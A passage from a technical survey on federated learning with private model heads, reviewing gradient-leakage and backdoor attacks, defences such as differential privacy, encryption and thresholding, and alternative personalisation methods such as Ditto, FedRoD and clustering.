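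Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) extended the idea to low-rank adapters in *MineGrad*. In tests on 16-token texts with adapters of rank 4, they recovered 97.8% to 99.8% of the tokens from batches of eight texts, depending on the dataset, and 41.6% to 52.2% from batches of 64. Reducing the rank gave little protection, because the coordinator could combine gradients from several layers.

These figures do not apply to private heads, because in MineGrad the coordinator also sets the weights of the output layer. A coordinator would need a different attack against parties using FedSA-LoRA, because MineGrad uses the gradients of matrix $B$, which those parties never send, and the gradient of $A$ is zero because the coordinator sets $B$ to zero. MineGrad is not designed to preserve the model's accuracy, but Sami and colleagues point out that a coordinator needs only one round and may have the data before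 anyone notices.

### Different trunks for different parties

Under secure aggregation, the coordinator can still influence what goes into the sum. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) exploited this in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. In their attack, the coordinator sends the normal trunk to one party and a trunk whose units never activate to the others. The other parties' gradients are then zero whatever data they hold.

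In the earlier example with updates of 5, −2 and 4, the coordinator learned only the sum, 7. If parties B and C receive the inactive trunk, they send masked zeros and the sum is 5, which is A's update. The attack works with any number of parties and does not break the cryptographic protocol.

Private heads help the attack slightly, because they keep the biases of the last layer out of the sum. When parties share the whole network, those biases still receive a gradient that the coordinator cannot easily suppress.

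B and C could notice that their gradients are zero, so Pasquini and colleagues also designed a less conspicuous attack that checks whether the target's batch contains one chosen record. In the target's trunk, the coordinator prepares two weights that receive a gradient only if it does. In everyone else's trunk, the coordinator disables only those two weights. Any gradient for them must therefore come from the target, so the coordinator also learns whose record it is.

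The test detected the record every time it was present and was about 99% accurate overall for batches of up to 128 images. Each batch was tested once with the record and once without it, so this accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If only one batch in 100 contained the record, about a third of the alarms would be correct, compared with 2.8% for the honest-but-curious test on summed gradients. False alarms came from similar-looking images, so an attacker could learn something about the party's data even from them.

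The parties can block both attacks by checking that they received the same trunk. Each party computes a hash of its trunk, signs it and sends it to the others. Messages usually pass through the coordinator, which could replace the hashes if they were not signed. The private heads do not affect the check because the parties compare only the trunk. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends checking that all parties hold the same model.

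Comparing hashes can add a round of messages. To avoid this, Pasquini and colleagues suggest that each pair of parties compute its masks from the trunk as well as its secret seed. If two parties hold different trunks, their masks do not cancel and the coordinator learns nothing useful. Both methods require parties to know one another's public keys in advance, which is easier for ten companies than for millions of phones. Neither method suits systems that deliberately combine updates from different versions of the trunk.

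A coordinator that sends all parties the same leaking trunk would pass the hash check, because matching hashes show only that the trunks are identical. Parties that start from random weights could generate them from an agreed seed and apply the summed updates themselves, but they would still have to verify the sums.

### Hidden behaviours planted by a party

A party can also cheat by planting a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The model works normally on other inputs. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some of its training records, changes their labels and takes part in training as usual.

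Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested four kinds of trigger against six personalisation methods in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*. In the tests on small photographs, one of 100 parties was dishonest and joined every tenth round. Half of its images carried the trigger, and those images made up 0.55% of all the training images. The table shows how often the trigger worked in an 18-layer network.

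| What the parties shared | Small pattern | Faint picture over the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 89.2% | 97.5% |
| Whole model, with each party also keeping its own version (Ditto) | 85.1% | 95.6% |
| Whole model, after which each party trained a new head | 39.3% | 47.2% |
| Trunk only (FedRep) | Below 10% | Below 20% |

With ten classes, a rate near 10% may be no better than chance. Yet FedRep's trunk had learned to recognise the trigger, since images containing it formed their own cluster in the trunk's output. The honest parties' heads had not been trained on these images, so they had not learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's label.

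The results for new heads are less reassuring. When parties had shared the whole model, training a new head on clean data left the trigger working almost half the time. Continuing to train the old head had almost no effect on the trigger. A newcomer who fits a head to someone else's trunk may therefore inherit part of a planted behaviour, depending on how the other parties trained the trunk.

Private normalisation layers also protected against the attack, but less reliably. With FedBN, the attack's success rate in the larger network was below 20% when parties had different data. When their data were similar, their normalisation layers became similar too, and the protection disappeared.

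Qin and colleagues tested only attackers who changed their own data, not attackers who also controlled their training or designed the trigger for private heads. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) introduced BapFL, an attack aimed at methods that keep part of the model private. It remained a significant threat under all six defences tested. The best of these, Multi-Krum, averages only updates that resemble one another, so the coordinator has to see each update. Secure aggregation protects honest parties' records by preventing this, so it can also hide a dishonest party's update.

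*Lurking in the shadows* (2024) found that existing attacks failed against personalised models on pictures of clothing, but developed an attack on methods that share all or part of the model. In *Bad-PFL* (2025), Fan, Hu and colleagues give a reason for the earlier failures: personalisation tends to remove the effect of triggers designed by hand. Their attack instead uses natural features of the data. A party's head has to respond to such features to do its own task, so training it on clean data may not remove the planted behaviour. Private heads therefore help against simple attacks, but the low success rates that Qin and colleagues found do not apply to an attacker who prepares for private heads.

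Private tasks may protect parties better than private heads for a common task. An attacker who does not know what the other parties predict cannot choose a label for them. The attacker could still try to make the trunk produce the same output for a record with the trigger as for some other record, so that any head would give both the same prediction.

### Do audits and self-interest prevent cheating?

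The designers of MELLODDY considered only honest-but-curious attackers. Oldenhof and colleagues say the consortium audited and verified the code of both the companies and the coordinator. They add that a company that manipulates its training data can lose more accuracy than the others, so it has no real incentive to cheat as long as it needs a good model.

The argument fits MELLODDY fairly well. The ten companies knew one another and wanted to use the result. The coordinator saw neither the trunk nor the summed gradients, so it could not easily design an altered trunk or learn what it revealed. Both would have been easier for a coordinator secretly working with one of the companies.

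Self-interest discourages only attacks that damage the attacker's own model. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, planted behaviours left accuracy on normal images almost unchanged. The test for a chosen record disables just two weights in the other parties' trunks, and a coordinator can finish it in one round. This deterrent also does not apply to attackers who do not need the model, such as a company about to leave, a hired coordinator, the supplier of a pretrained model, or someone who has broken into a party's computers.

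Auditing the code does not rule out cheating either, because many of these attacks work even when the code is correct. Qin and colleagues' attacker changed only its data, and Feng and Tramèr's victims trained a corrupted model with ordinary software. Fowl and colleagues describe a similar problem with services that let outside organisations train their own models on people's phones. The organisation cannot change the phone's software, but it supplies the model that the software trains.

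## What reduces the leakage, and what does it cost?

Only differential privacy provably protects a party from the other parties and from later buyers of the trunk. The noise it requires can reduce accuracy by a tolerable amount when there are thousands of parties, but with ten it makes the model too inaccurate to be useful. Encryption doesn't reduce accuracy, but it takes more computing time and hides updates only from the coordinator. Several less demanding measures have stopped particular attacks, but there is no proof that they would stop others.

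### Clipping, noise and the total epsilon

Differential privacy for whole parties adds two steps to a training round. The coordinator first shortens any trunk update $g$ that is longer than a fixed limit $\psi$:

$$\mathrm{clip}(g) = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\psi}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

With $\psi = 1$, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0, −0.5) stays as it is. Changing one party's data can now move the average of $P$ updates by at most $2\psi/P$. The coordinator then adds enough random noise to every weight in the average to hide a change of that size.

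Each round reveals a little more, so $\varepsilon$ has to cover all the rounds together. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, show that for $T$ rounds it is enough to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\hat\sigma = C\,\frac{\psi\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{P\,\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is a constant. A run with 100 times as many rounds needs ten times the noise, while a run with ten times as many parties needs a tenth of it.

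Apart from the small failure probability $\delta$, an observer's estimate of the odds that a party took part can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the party took part can become at most 73% sure when $\varepsilon$ is 1, but 99.9% sure when it is 7.3.

Record-level protection is weaker but reduces accuracy less. A party clips the gradient of each record separately and adds the noise itself before sending the update. The noise is then diluted by the number of records in the batch instead of the number of parties, so an organisation with large batches can tolerate more of it. The guarantee is weaker for groups of related records. If a company has 20 similar molecules and $\varepsilon$ is 1 for each, then $\varepsilon$ for the whole series is 20. Record-level noise also does not hide general facts about a party's data, such as which kinds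 of molecule it works on.

### Why the head needs no noise

Each party keeps its head private, so only the trunk needs protection. In this setup, called the billboard model, the coordinator posts noisy results where everyone can read them, and each party combines them with its own data to fit a model that it keeps private. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) describes the resulting guarantee, joint differential privacy. Even if all the other parties pool their trunks, heads and predictions, what they hold barely depends on the remaining party's data. This holds because their heads depend on that party only through the trunk, and further computation cannot weaken the trunk's guarantee.

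A party that publishes its head or its predictions loses its own protection, because it fitted the head without noise. The other parties remain protected, because the head contains their data only through the noisy trunk. In the extreme case where a party has one record and its head is a single weight, $\varphi = y/h$, anyone who knows the input can compute $h$ from the trunk and multiply by $\varphi$ to get the label $y$. To publish safely, the party would have to train a separate copy of the head with record-level noise, and it has only its own records to average out that noise.

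The guarantee also does not protect the parties from a coordinator that receives their updates before adding noise. The parties can add the noise themselves, but if each adds enough to hide its update on its own, the noise in the average is $\sqrt{P}$ times larger for $P$ parties, or ten times larger for 100. Secure aggregation avoids most of this increase because each party adds only a small share of the noise, and the coordinator sees only a sum that contains all the shares.

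*Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (2024) compares billboard protocols, which post one result for everyone, with protocols that give each party a separate result. If each party needs only one of $d$ numbers, a protocol with separate results can give each party just that number, while a billboard has to carry nearly all $d$ accurately, and its noise grows with $d$. In return, a billboard also serves people outside the training group. The paper proves that private training on a billboard is equivalent to private metalearning, which produces a shared part that these people can adapt to their own data.

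### Proofs for a noisy linear trunk

The theory starts from the linear model that Collins and colleagues used for FedRep, which has a shared matrix and a private vector, or head, for each party. In 2021, Jain and colleagues gave an algorithm for this model that provides party-level privacy. It solves exactly for the heads and then for the shared matrix. Snedeker and colleagues point out that the second step needs every party's data in one place and that the proof assumes all inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) uses the same billboard arrangement but lets each user keep a sparse correction to the shared model as well as a private vector.

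*Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* instead introduced PPSGD, which trains a global model with noise and a local model without it. CENTAUR, the method in *Share Your Representation Only* (2023), again splits the network into a trunk and heads, and adds noise to the trunk updates. In the linear case, it converges quickly to a region around the best solution. The region's radius is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ doubles it.

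Snedeker and colleagues' algorithm is a private version of FedRep that also allows for noise in the labels:

1. Each party sets half its records aside and uses the rest for the training rounds.
2. In each round, it draws two separate batches. It finds the best head on the first batch, then computes the trunk gradient on the second.
3. The coordinator clips the trunk gradients, averages them, adds noise and takes a step. It then makes the trunk's columns orthonormal.
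4. After the last round, each party fits a final head to the records it set aside and keeps it.

Ordinary FedRep uses the same records to train the head and the trunk. Snedeker and colleagues use separate batches, which lets them prove a tighter limit on the length of the gradients. They can then clip them at a lower threshold and add less noise.

The proof makes much the same assumptions about the inputs and the true heads as the proof for ordinary FedRep, except that the heads' lengths can differ as long as they are bounded. The starting trunk must again overlap somewhat with the true one. The coordinator finds such a start by computing a singular value decomposition of noisy statistics. The noise closes the gap in ordinary FedRep, whose parties send similar statistics without it.

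With $m$ records per party, the average squared error exceeds that of the true trunk and heads by at most about

$$\frac{d^2 k}{P^2 \varepsilon^2 \sigma_{\min}^4} + \frac{d}{P\,m\,\sigma_{\min}^4}.$$

This leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the heads and the label noise. As before, $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how well the heads cover the $k$ directions. The two terms also exclude the error of order $k/m$ that a party makes when it fits its head to noisy labels. Adding more parties cannot reduce this error.

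The second term is the usual error from learning the trunk from limited data, and the first is the error added by the privacy noise. The trunk gradient has $dk$ entries, so the clipping limit is about $\sqrt{dk}$ and the noise on each entry is about $\sqrt{dk}/(P\varepsilon)$. Across the trunk matrix's $d$ rows, the noise adds up to about $\sqrt{d}$ times that, or $d\sqrt{k}/(P\varepsilon)$, and squaring this gives the first term. Jain and colleagues' privacy term for the same kind of problem was larger by a factor of about $dk$.

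If we ignore $\sigma_{\min}$, a trunk with 100 inputs and 5 outputs needs about 2,200 parties to bring the privacy term down to 0.01 at $\varepsilon = 1$. For the typical trunk trained by the ten drug companies, with 32,000 inputs and 6,000 outputs, bringing the term down even to 1 would take about 2.5 million parties.

Snedeker and colleagues also prove a bound for yes-or-no classification that does not depend on the number of inputs. They compress the inputs with a random projection that roughly preserves distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform). The bound requires inputs of limited length and counts predictions that are correct by a narrow margin as errors. Their construction is information-theoretic, so it shows that such accuracy is possible but gives no practical way to train.

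### Noise in real networks

Evidence from deep networks suggests that noise does less damage when each party keeps part of the network private. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with 20 parties and $\varepsilon = 4$. They applied the protection before the updates reached the coordinator, which is a harsher setting than the methods were designed for.

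| Method | Part that receives noise | Accuracy, small photographs | Accuracy, handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | None | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| One shared model with noise | Everything | 29.1% | 35.1% |
| CENTAUR | Trunk | 50.9% | 68.8% |
| PPSGD | Global part | 52.2% | 71.2% |

Adding noise to only the shared part saved more than 20 points of accuracy on the photographs, but accuracy was still almost 20 points lower than when training without noise. Guo and colleagues did not report how accurate the parties were when they trained alone, so the private parts might account for much of the accuracy, with the noisy shared part contributing little.

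The MELLODDY audit gave a worse result. Pejo and colleagues trained one network on pooled ChEMBL data, with 295,750 samples and 2,808 tasks. To protect single records, they clipped gradients to a length of 2.5 and added noise at one of two levels. Noise of 1.0 gave $\varepsilon = 7.3$ but destroyed the model's accuracy. Noise of 0.1 slightly improved generalisation, but $\varepsilon$ rose to 184,365, which is too large to give any meaningful privacy guarantee.

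The audit used this setting because it should be easier than the real one. Training on pooled data should work at least as well as joint training, and protecting one record takes less noise than protecting all of a company's records. But the test was too strict in one respect, because it added noise to the gradients of the whole model, and private heads would need none. The audit therefore doesn't measure how much worse a model performs when only its trunk is trained with noise.

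Even so, clean heads would probably not have made party-level protection workable. A MELLODDY run with 50 batches per pass and 20 passes has 1,000 rounds. With $C = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula for $\hat\sigma$ gives noise of 10.7 times the clipping limit on every trunk weight. The noise on a single weight would typically be larger than a company's entire clipped update. With 10,000 companies, the noise on each weight would be about 1% of the clipping limit.

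The number of weights matters as well as the number of parties. The audit's trunk had 1.28 million weights. A noise level of 1.0 usually means that each weight receives noise with a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit. At that level, the noise vector is about 1,100 times as long as the longest permitted gradient of one record. Noise partly averages out over many steps, so training can still work when a batch's noise is longer than its gradient, but the imbalance here is large. Fingerprints make it worse because they leave many trunk gradients at zero, and noise is added to all of them.

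Lowering the learning rate does not solve the problem. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* analyses training on a loss with a single, well-curved minimum. With a fixed learning rate, noise can leave the final loss above the minimum by an amount proportional to the learning rate and the square of the noise. A lower learning rate reduces this gap but requires more rounds, which in turn require more noise if $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

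The proofs and the audit do not contradict each other, because the proofs describe a small trunk trained by many parties, while MELLODDY had a very large trunk and few parties. For a consortium of hospitals or drug companies, party-level differential privacy is unlikely to leave a useful model unless the trunk is much smaller. It is much better suited to a keyboard app with millions of users.

### Thresholds, dropout and compression

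Pejo and colleagues rejected noise and looked for methods with smaller drawbacks to defeat their own two membership tests, one on the trunk's outputs and one on the summed gradients.

Like larger batches, dropout weakened the gradient test. It switches off a random share of the inputs at each training step, so a molecule's full fingerprint no longer appears in the gradient. A dropout rate of 0.2 made little difference to the attack, but rates of 0.6 and above clearly reduced the attack's accuracy and made the model slightly worse.

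They also tried three ways of sending fewer gradients. In the table, guessing would give each test an accuracy of 50%.

| What each party sends | Model accuracy | Test on trunk outputs | Test on summed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gradients | 70.8% | 62.0% | 82.4% |
| Gradients above a threshold | 73.4% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Largest 20% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 50.6% |
| Largest 80% | 55.1% | 55.3% | 66.3% |
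| Random 20%, the same for all parties | 54.3% | 60.4% | 50.0% |
| Random 80%, the same for all parties | 55.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |

Pejo and colleagues explain that a gradient entry that only one record affects tends to be small, so setting entries below a threshold to zero removes many of those that reveal a record. Fewer than 10% of the gradients were non-zero after thresholding. The audit gives the threshold as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another, so the actual value is uncertain.

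Only thresholding had the mild effect on accuracy that the audit attributes to compression in general. The other two methods lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Oddly, sending 80% of the gradients lowered it as much as sending 20%, so something other than the missing gradients may have contributed to the drop. The cause matters because MELLODDY itself sent random subsets, and its joint models still improved on the companies' own.

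A score of 50% after thresholding shows only that one particular test failed. Few fingerprint positions still have enough non-zero gradients to count as used, so the test rarely reports a match. An attacker who knew about the threshold could count a position as used if it had even one non-zero gradient, and could combine many rounds. Pejo and colleagues state that these measures offer no formal guarantee, and *A Unified Control Framework* warns that many defences struggle against attacks adapted to them.

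The same framework paper proposes a defence called NODE, which adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient. The noise shrinks in proportion to the gradient, so the angle between the altered and true gradients stays the same and each step still goes partly in the right direction. In tests on photographs and chest X-rays, NODE blocked several inversion attacks and kept accuracy competitive.

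The fixed angle could itself help an attacker. An attacker with the whole model could compute the gradient of a suspected record and check whether it makes exactly that angle with the update. A secret head would make this check harder, because the attacker could not compute the gradient directly. This attack is inferred from the design and has not been tested, but it shows why resisting existing attacks is little evidence of resisting new ones.

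### A private code that generates the trunk

Guo and colleagues propose HyperFL++, a method that changes what the parties share. Each party keeps its classifier and a code of 128 numbers private. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns the code into that party's trunk. The parties send only the hypernetwork's weights for averaging. Their trunks can differ because their codes differ.

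A hypernetwork is normally much larger than the network it generates. The earlier version, HyperFL, sent 6.9 million values per round for a network of about 106,000 weights. HyperFL++ stores each long row of the hypernetwork as two short ones and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, so two rows of 100 numbers produce a row of 10,000. This reduces the message to about 85,000 values, fewer than the generated network has.

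Guo and colleagues tested HyperFL++ against Geiping and colleagues' search-based attack on 50 images, with one image per batch. Without a defence, the reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 32.6 decibels for handwritten characters and 16.2 for small photographs. With HyperFL++, the ratios fell to 8.9 and 8.3, about the same as with differential privacy, and the reconstructions were unrecognisable.

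HyperFL++ was more accurate than a single shared model in seven of eight settings. On small photographs with 20 parties, for example, it scored 71.8% and the shared model 70.0%. The exception was the same photographs with 100 parties, where it scored 74.8% and the shared model 76.2%. Each round took about twice as much computation, but on the photographs HyperFL++ reached a target accuracy in 42 rounds instead of 123.

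The experiments do not show that the hypernetwork is responsible for either result. A private classifier often raises accuracy when parties hold different classes, and it also leaves the attacker with less information. Guo and colleagues did not compare HyperFL++ with FedPer or FedRep, which have private classifiers but no hypernetwork. They also did not test membership inference or an attack designed for HyperFL++.

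Their argument that reconstruction is practically impossible has two weaknesses. First, they say the attacker would need the private classifier, but an attacker can instead search for the error signal that enters the trunk. Second, they treat all the trunk weights as unknown, but at the start of a round the attacker knows the hypernetwork and needs to find only the 128-number code.

The chain rule points to a further leak. Suppose the last layer of an uncompressed hypernetwork computes each trunk weight as $\theta_j = \sum_r a_r H_{rj}$, where the values $a_r$ come from the private code. The gradients that the party sends are then

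$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H_{rj}} = a_r \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_j},$$

so each row of $H$ receives the whole trunk gradient multiplied by one unknown number. In the earlier example, the record (2, 0, 5) produced the weight gradients (2, 0, 5) and a bias gradient of 1. With $a_r = 0.5$, an observer would see (1, 0, 2.5) and 0.5, and dividing one by the other gives the record again.

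The division has the same limits as before. The compression in HyperFL++ would also prevent it, because the observer would see only weighted sums of the trunk's gradients. But those sums still depend on the records, and HyperFL++ gives no formal bound on what they reveal.

### Encrypting the updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a coordinator add numbers it cannot read. Each party encrypts its trunk update, the coordinator combines the encrypted updates, and the parties decrypt the result. The most common scheme for neural networks, CKKS, works with decimal numbers and introduces small rounding errors.

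The overhead depends mainly on how much of the network the parties share. In *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning*, Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon (2026) measured it on a desktop computer, comparing FedPer with sharing the whole model.

| Task | Part encrypted | Encryption and decryption | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Whole model | 7.5 s | 9.2 s |
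| Handwriting | Trunk | 0.06 s | 1.8 s |
| Sentiment of tweets | Whole model | 9.3 s | 11.1 s |
| Sentiment of tweets | Trunk | 9.3 s | 11.2 s |

In the handwriting network, the trunk contained only a small share of the weights, so with a private head, encryption added very little overhead. Traffic fell from at least 257 MB per round to less than 4 MB. In the tweet network, nearly all the weights were in the trunk, so a private head did not reduce the overhead. The drug companies' typical model resembles the tweet network. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, encrypting and decrypting 192 million of them would take about 3.7 minutes per round on the same computer, while MELLODDY's batches already took two to ten minutes each.

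Encryption did not reduce accuracy as long as CKKS kept enough precision. The size of the inner prime controls how many decimal places it keeps. At 18 bits the models failed, and at 22 bits accuracy on handwriting began to fall after 25 rounds as errors accumulated. At 26 bits and above, the results matched unencrypted training.

Like secure aggregation, this encryption protects against the coordinator but not against fellow parties, who decrypt the combined trunk and can still run a membership test on it. In Saengtong and colleagues' design, all parties share one decryption key, so a coordinator that obtained it from any of them could read every party's updates. The coordinator also sees how many records each party has, as in ordinary FedPer.

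Encrypting only part of the update adds less overhead than encrypting all of it. *SelectiveShield* (Li, Yan and Liu, 2025) scores each weight by its squared gradient, an estimate of how strongly the weight depends on the data. Each party lists its highest-scoring weights. The parties encrypt the weights that enough of them list, and each party keeps the rest of its list private and adds noise to all its other weights. The private weights are therefore scattered through the network instead of forming a head. A separate, trusted server holds the decryption key, so no party can read another's update.

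In one test on small photographs, encrypting 32% of the weights took 23.5 seconds, compared with 29.7 seconds for training. Encrypting 0.7% still took 6.4 seconds, so there is a substantial fixed overhead. At $\varepsilon = 1$, Li and colleagues reported better accuracy than ordinary training with noise. Their best settings reached 41.6% on photographs in 100 classes, compared with 24.5% for ordinary training with noise. But in six of their 48 settings on that dataset, accuracy was about 1%, no better than guessing.

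Encrypting a small share of the weights did not hide which labels a party had. Li and colleagues switched off the noise and ran an attack that recovers labels from gradients. The attack scored 0.9 out of 1 for identifying which labels were present when 2% of the weights were encrypted and 1% were private, compared with 0.4 when 29% were encrypted and 13% were private. At the smaller shares, the noise would have to provide most of the protection.

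The lists of sensitive weights may also leak information, because they depend on the data and the parties exchange them. In a network that takes fingerprints as input, if none of a company's molecules contain a certain fragment, the squared gradients for that fragment's input weights are zero. A company's list could therefore show competitors which fragments its molecules contain. The value of $\varepsilon$ covers the noisy weights but not the lists.

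### Defences and their prices

| Defence | What it stops | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Party-level differential privacy for the trunk | Limits membership inference and attribution by fellow parties and buyers; also by the coordinator if the noise comes first | Unusable accuracy likely with ten parties and a large trunk; much less noise with thousands |
| Record-level differential privacy | Limits inference about one record, but not about a party's data as a whole | Destroyed accuracy in the audit at $\varepsilon = 7.3$ |
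| Thresholding | Stopped one of the audit's membership tests and weakened the other; no proof | No loss of accuracy in the audit |
| High dropout, large batches | Weaken the test on summed gradients; no proof | Slightly lower accuracy |
| NODE | Several known inversion attacks; no $\varepsilon$ | Small loss of accuracy |
| HyperFL++ | One inversion attack on single images; no proof | About twice the computation per round |
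| Secure aggregation | Stops an honest-but-curious coordinator from reading separate updates | In MELLODDY's version, a round fails if any party is missing |
| Homomorphic encryption | Stops the coordinator from reading updates, unless it obtains the key | From 0.06 to 9.3 seconds per round in tests, and more traffic |
| Selective encryption with noise | Hides some weights from the coordinator; the noise must protect the rest | A trusted key server, and unstable accuracy in some settings |
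| Resetting units that few records activate | Nearly all of SRATTA's recovery of records; no proof | Withholds 4% to 26% of first-layer units |

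## How does the split compare with other ways of personalising a shared model?

Private heads are the natural choice when parties predict different things. When all parties predict the same classes, one shared model that each party fine-tunes on its own data is often at least as accurate. There is too little evidence to rank the designs by how much they leak.

### The alternatives

The survey *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) groups methods by whether they work on the data, the model, its architecture or the similarities between parties. Private heads change the architecture, whereas in most of the alternatives the parties share a complete model. In the formulas below, $u$ stands for all the weights of a shared model, $v_p$ for all the weights of party $p$'s own model, and $L_p$ for the party's average loss.

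Local fine-tuning is the simplest alternative. The parties first train one model by federated averaging (FedAvg), which minimises

$$\sum_p w_p \, L_p(u).$$

Each party then trains its copy for a few more passes through its own records. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) warns that this can cause overfitting, and proposes fitting the last layer first, then the whole model.

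Per-FedAvg looks for starting weights that work well after a step of local training, instead of weights that work well as they are:

$$\min_u \sum_p w_p \, L_p\big(u - \alpha \nabla L_p(u)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. A party needs at least two batches of data for this. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *GPFL*, could not run Per-FedAvg with 500 parties because some of them had too few records.

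Ditto gives each party a complete private model and penalises its distance from the shared one. FedAvg trains $u$ as usual, while party $p$ also minimises

$$L_p(v_p) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_p - u \rVert^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the party trains alone, and a very large $\lambda$ makes its model a copy of the shared one. pFedMe uses the same penalty but chooses $u$ so that the private models do well:

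$$\min_u \sum_p w_p \min_{v_p} \Big( L_p(v_p) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_p - u \rVert^2 \Big).$$

In APFL, each party $p$ mixes its private weights $v_p$ with the shared weights $u$ and predicts with $\alpha_p v_p + (1-\alpha_p)u$. It trains $v_p$ to minimise the loss $L_p$ of this mixture and can also adjust $\alpha_p$ during training.

Clustering trains one model for each group of similar parties. With $K$ models, the objective is

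$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_K} \sum_p w_p \min_k L_p(u_k).$$

In a common version, IFCA, each party tries all $K$ models and trains the one with the lowest loss. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) introduces FedFew, in which every party contributes to all the models, but most to those that fit it best. FedFew gives more weight to parties that none of the models fit well.

pFedHN places a hypernetwork $H$ at the coordinator, together with a short code $e_p$ for each party, and minimises

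$$\sum_p w_p \, L_p\big(H(e_p)\big)$$

over the hypernetwork's weights and the codes. A party trains the model it receives for a few steps and returns the change, which the coordinator uses to update both. In HyperFL++, by contrast, the party keeps its code and runs the hypernetwork itself.

FedRoD puts two heads on a shared trunk. The trunk and a shared head, with weights $\psi$, train on a loss $L_p^{\text{bal}}$ that corrects for how common each class is at the party. A private head then adjusts the shared head's predictions:

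$$\min_{\theta,\psi} \sum_p w_p \, L_p^{\text{bal}}(\theta,\psi), \qquad \min_{\varphi_p} L_p(\theta,\psi,\varphi_p) \ \text{ for each party.}$$

The private head's errors never reach the trunk, so unlike in FedPer, they do not affect what the party sends.

Parties can also exchange predictions instead of weights. In FedMD, they all run their models on the same public records, and the coordinator averages the predictions into $\bar f(x)$. Each party then trains its model to match this average as well as its own labels, which roughly amounts to minimising

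$$L_p(v_p) + \mu \sum_{x \in \text{public}} \lVert f_p(x) - \bar f(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $f_p(x)$ is the party's own prediction and $\mu$ sets how much agreement counts. The models can have completely different designs. FLuID, published in 2025, applied the idea to drug discovery with eight pharmaceutical companies. Their private models labelled public molecules, and a new model trained on the combined labels.

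### What a single record can teach each method

The two-party example from earlier shows when each approach works better. Party A's ideal weights are (2, 4) and party B's are (−1, −2). The best single model is their average, (0.5, 1), and the best trunk is (1, 2).

Suppose party C joins with one record, with input (1, 0) and label 3. Its ideal weights are (3, 6), so the correct prediction for the input (0, 1) is 6. Fine-tuning the shared model on C's record changes only the first weight, because the second input is zero, so the model still predicts 1 for (0, 1). Ditto and Per-FedAvg also leave the second weight at 1. With clustering, C would choose A's model, which predicts 4. With the split, C fits a head of 3 to the trunk and correctly predicts 6.

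Now suppose all three parties have the same ideal weights, (2, 4), but C's label is 3 instead of 2 because of a measurement error. C's head is again 3, so it predicts 6 when the correct answer is 4. Even if C fine-tunes the shared model until it fits the faulty label, the weights only change from (2, 4) to (3, 4), and the model still predicts the correct answer, 4.

The split works well when parties use the same features in different ways. If they use them in the same way, each private head is still trained only on one party's records and doesn't benefit from what the other parties have learned about the output.

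### What each design sends and stores

The next table gives traffic in each direction as a multiple of the size of a complete model. The memory column gives the approximate number of complete models a party must hold in memory during training. The last column assumes that no secure aggregation hides individual updates.

| Design | What leaves the party | May labels differ? | Traffic | Memory | Joining late | What the coordinator sees |
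|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private heads | Trunk update | Yes | Trunk's share of 1 | 1 | Fit a head | Trunk update |
| Fine-tuning | Update for the whole model | No | 1 | 1 | Fine-tune the finished model | Whole update, including the last layer |
| Per-FedAvg | Update for the whole model | No | 1 | 1, plus a temporary copy | Take a few steps from the finished model | Whole update |
| Ditto, pFedMe | Update for the shared model | No | 1 | 2 | Train a private model near the shared one | Shared model's update, not the private model |
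| APFL | Update for the shared model | No | 1 | 2 | Train a private model and choose the mixture | Shared model's update, not the private model |
| Clustering (IFCA) | Update for one model, and the choice of model | Only between groups | 1 up, K down | 1 to K | Try all the models and choose one | Update, and which parties are similar |
| pFedHN | Change to the party's own model | Only with private heads added | 1 | 1 | Coordinator fits a new code | Every party's own model |
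| FedRoD | Updates for the trunk and shared head | No | 1 | 1, plus a small head | Use the shared head immediately | Everything except the private head |
| Prediction exchange | Predictions on public records | No | Number of records × outputs | 1, of any design | Train on the averaged predictions | Predictions |

The methods marked "No" could handle different labels if the shared model had an output for every task of every party. But the parties would then have to reveal their tasks, which the drug companies refused to do, and most outputs would each be trained on only one party's records.

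Private heads often save little traffic. Khan (2026), in *ORDERS*, calculated that they save 5.47% for a small image network and 0.78% for a text network. Exchanging predictions can save much more. Predictions for 5,000 public images in ten classes take up 200 KB. Predictions for 100,000 molecules and 1,000 tasks take up 400 MB, about half the size of the drug companies' trunk update.

pFedHN does not work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the coordinator needs each party's change separately to update its code. Clustering can use it within each group, but a smaller group hides each party less well.

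### How accurate are they?

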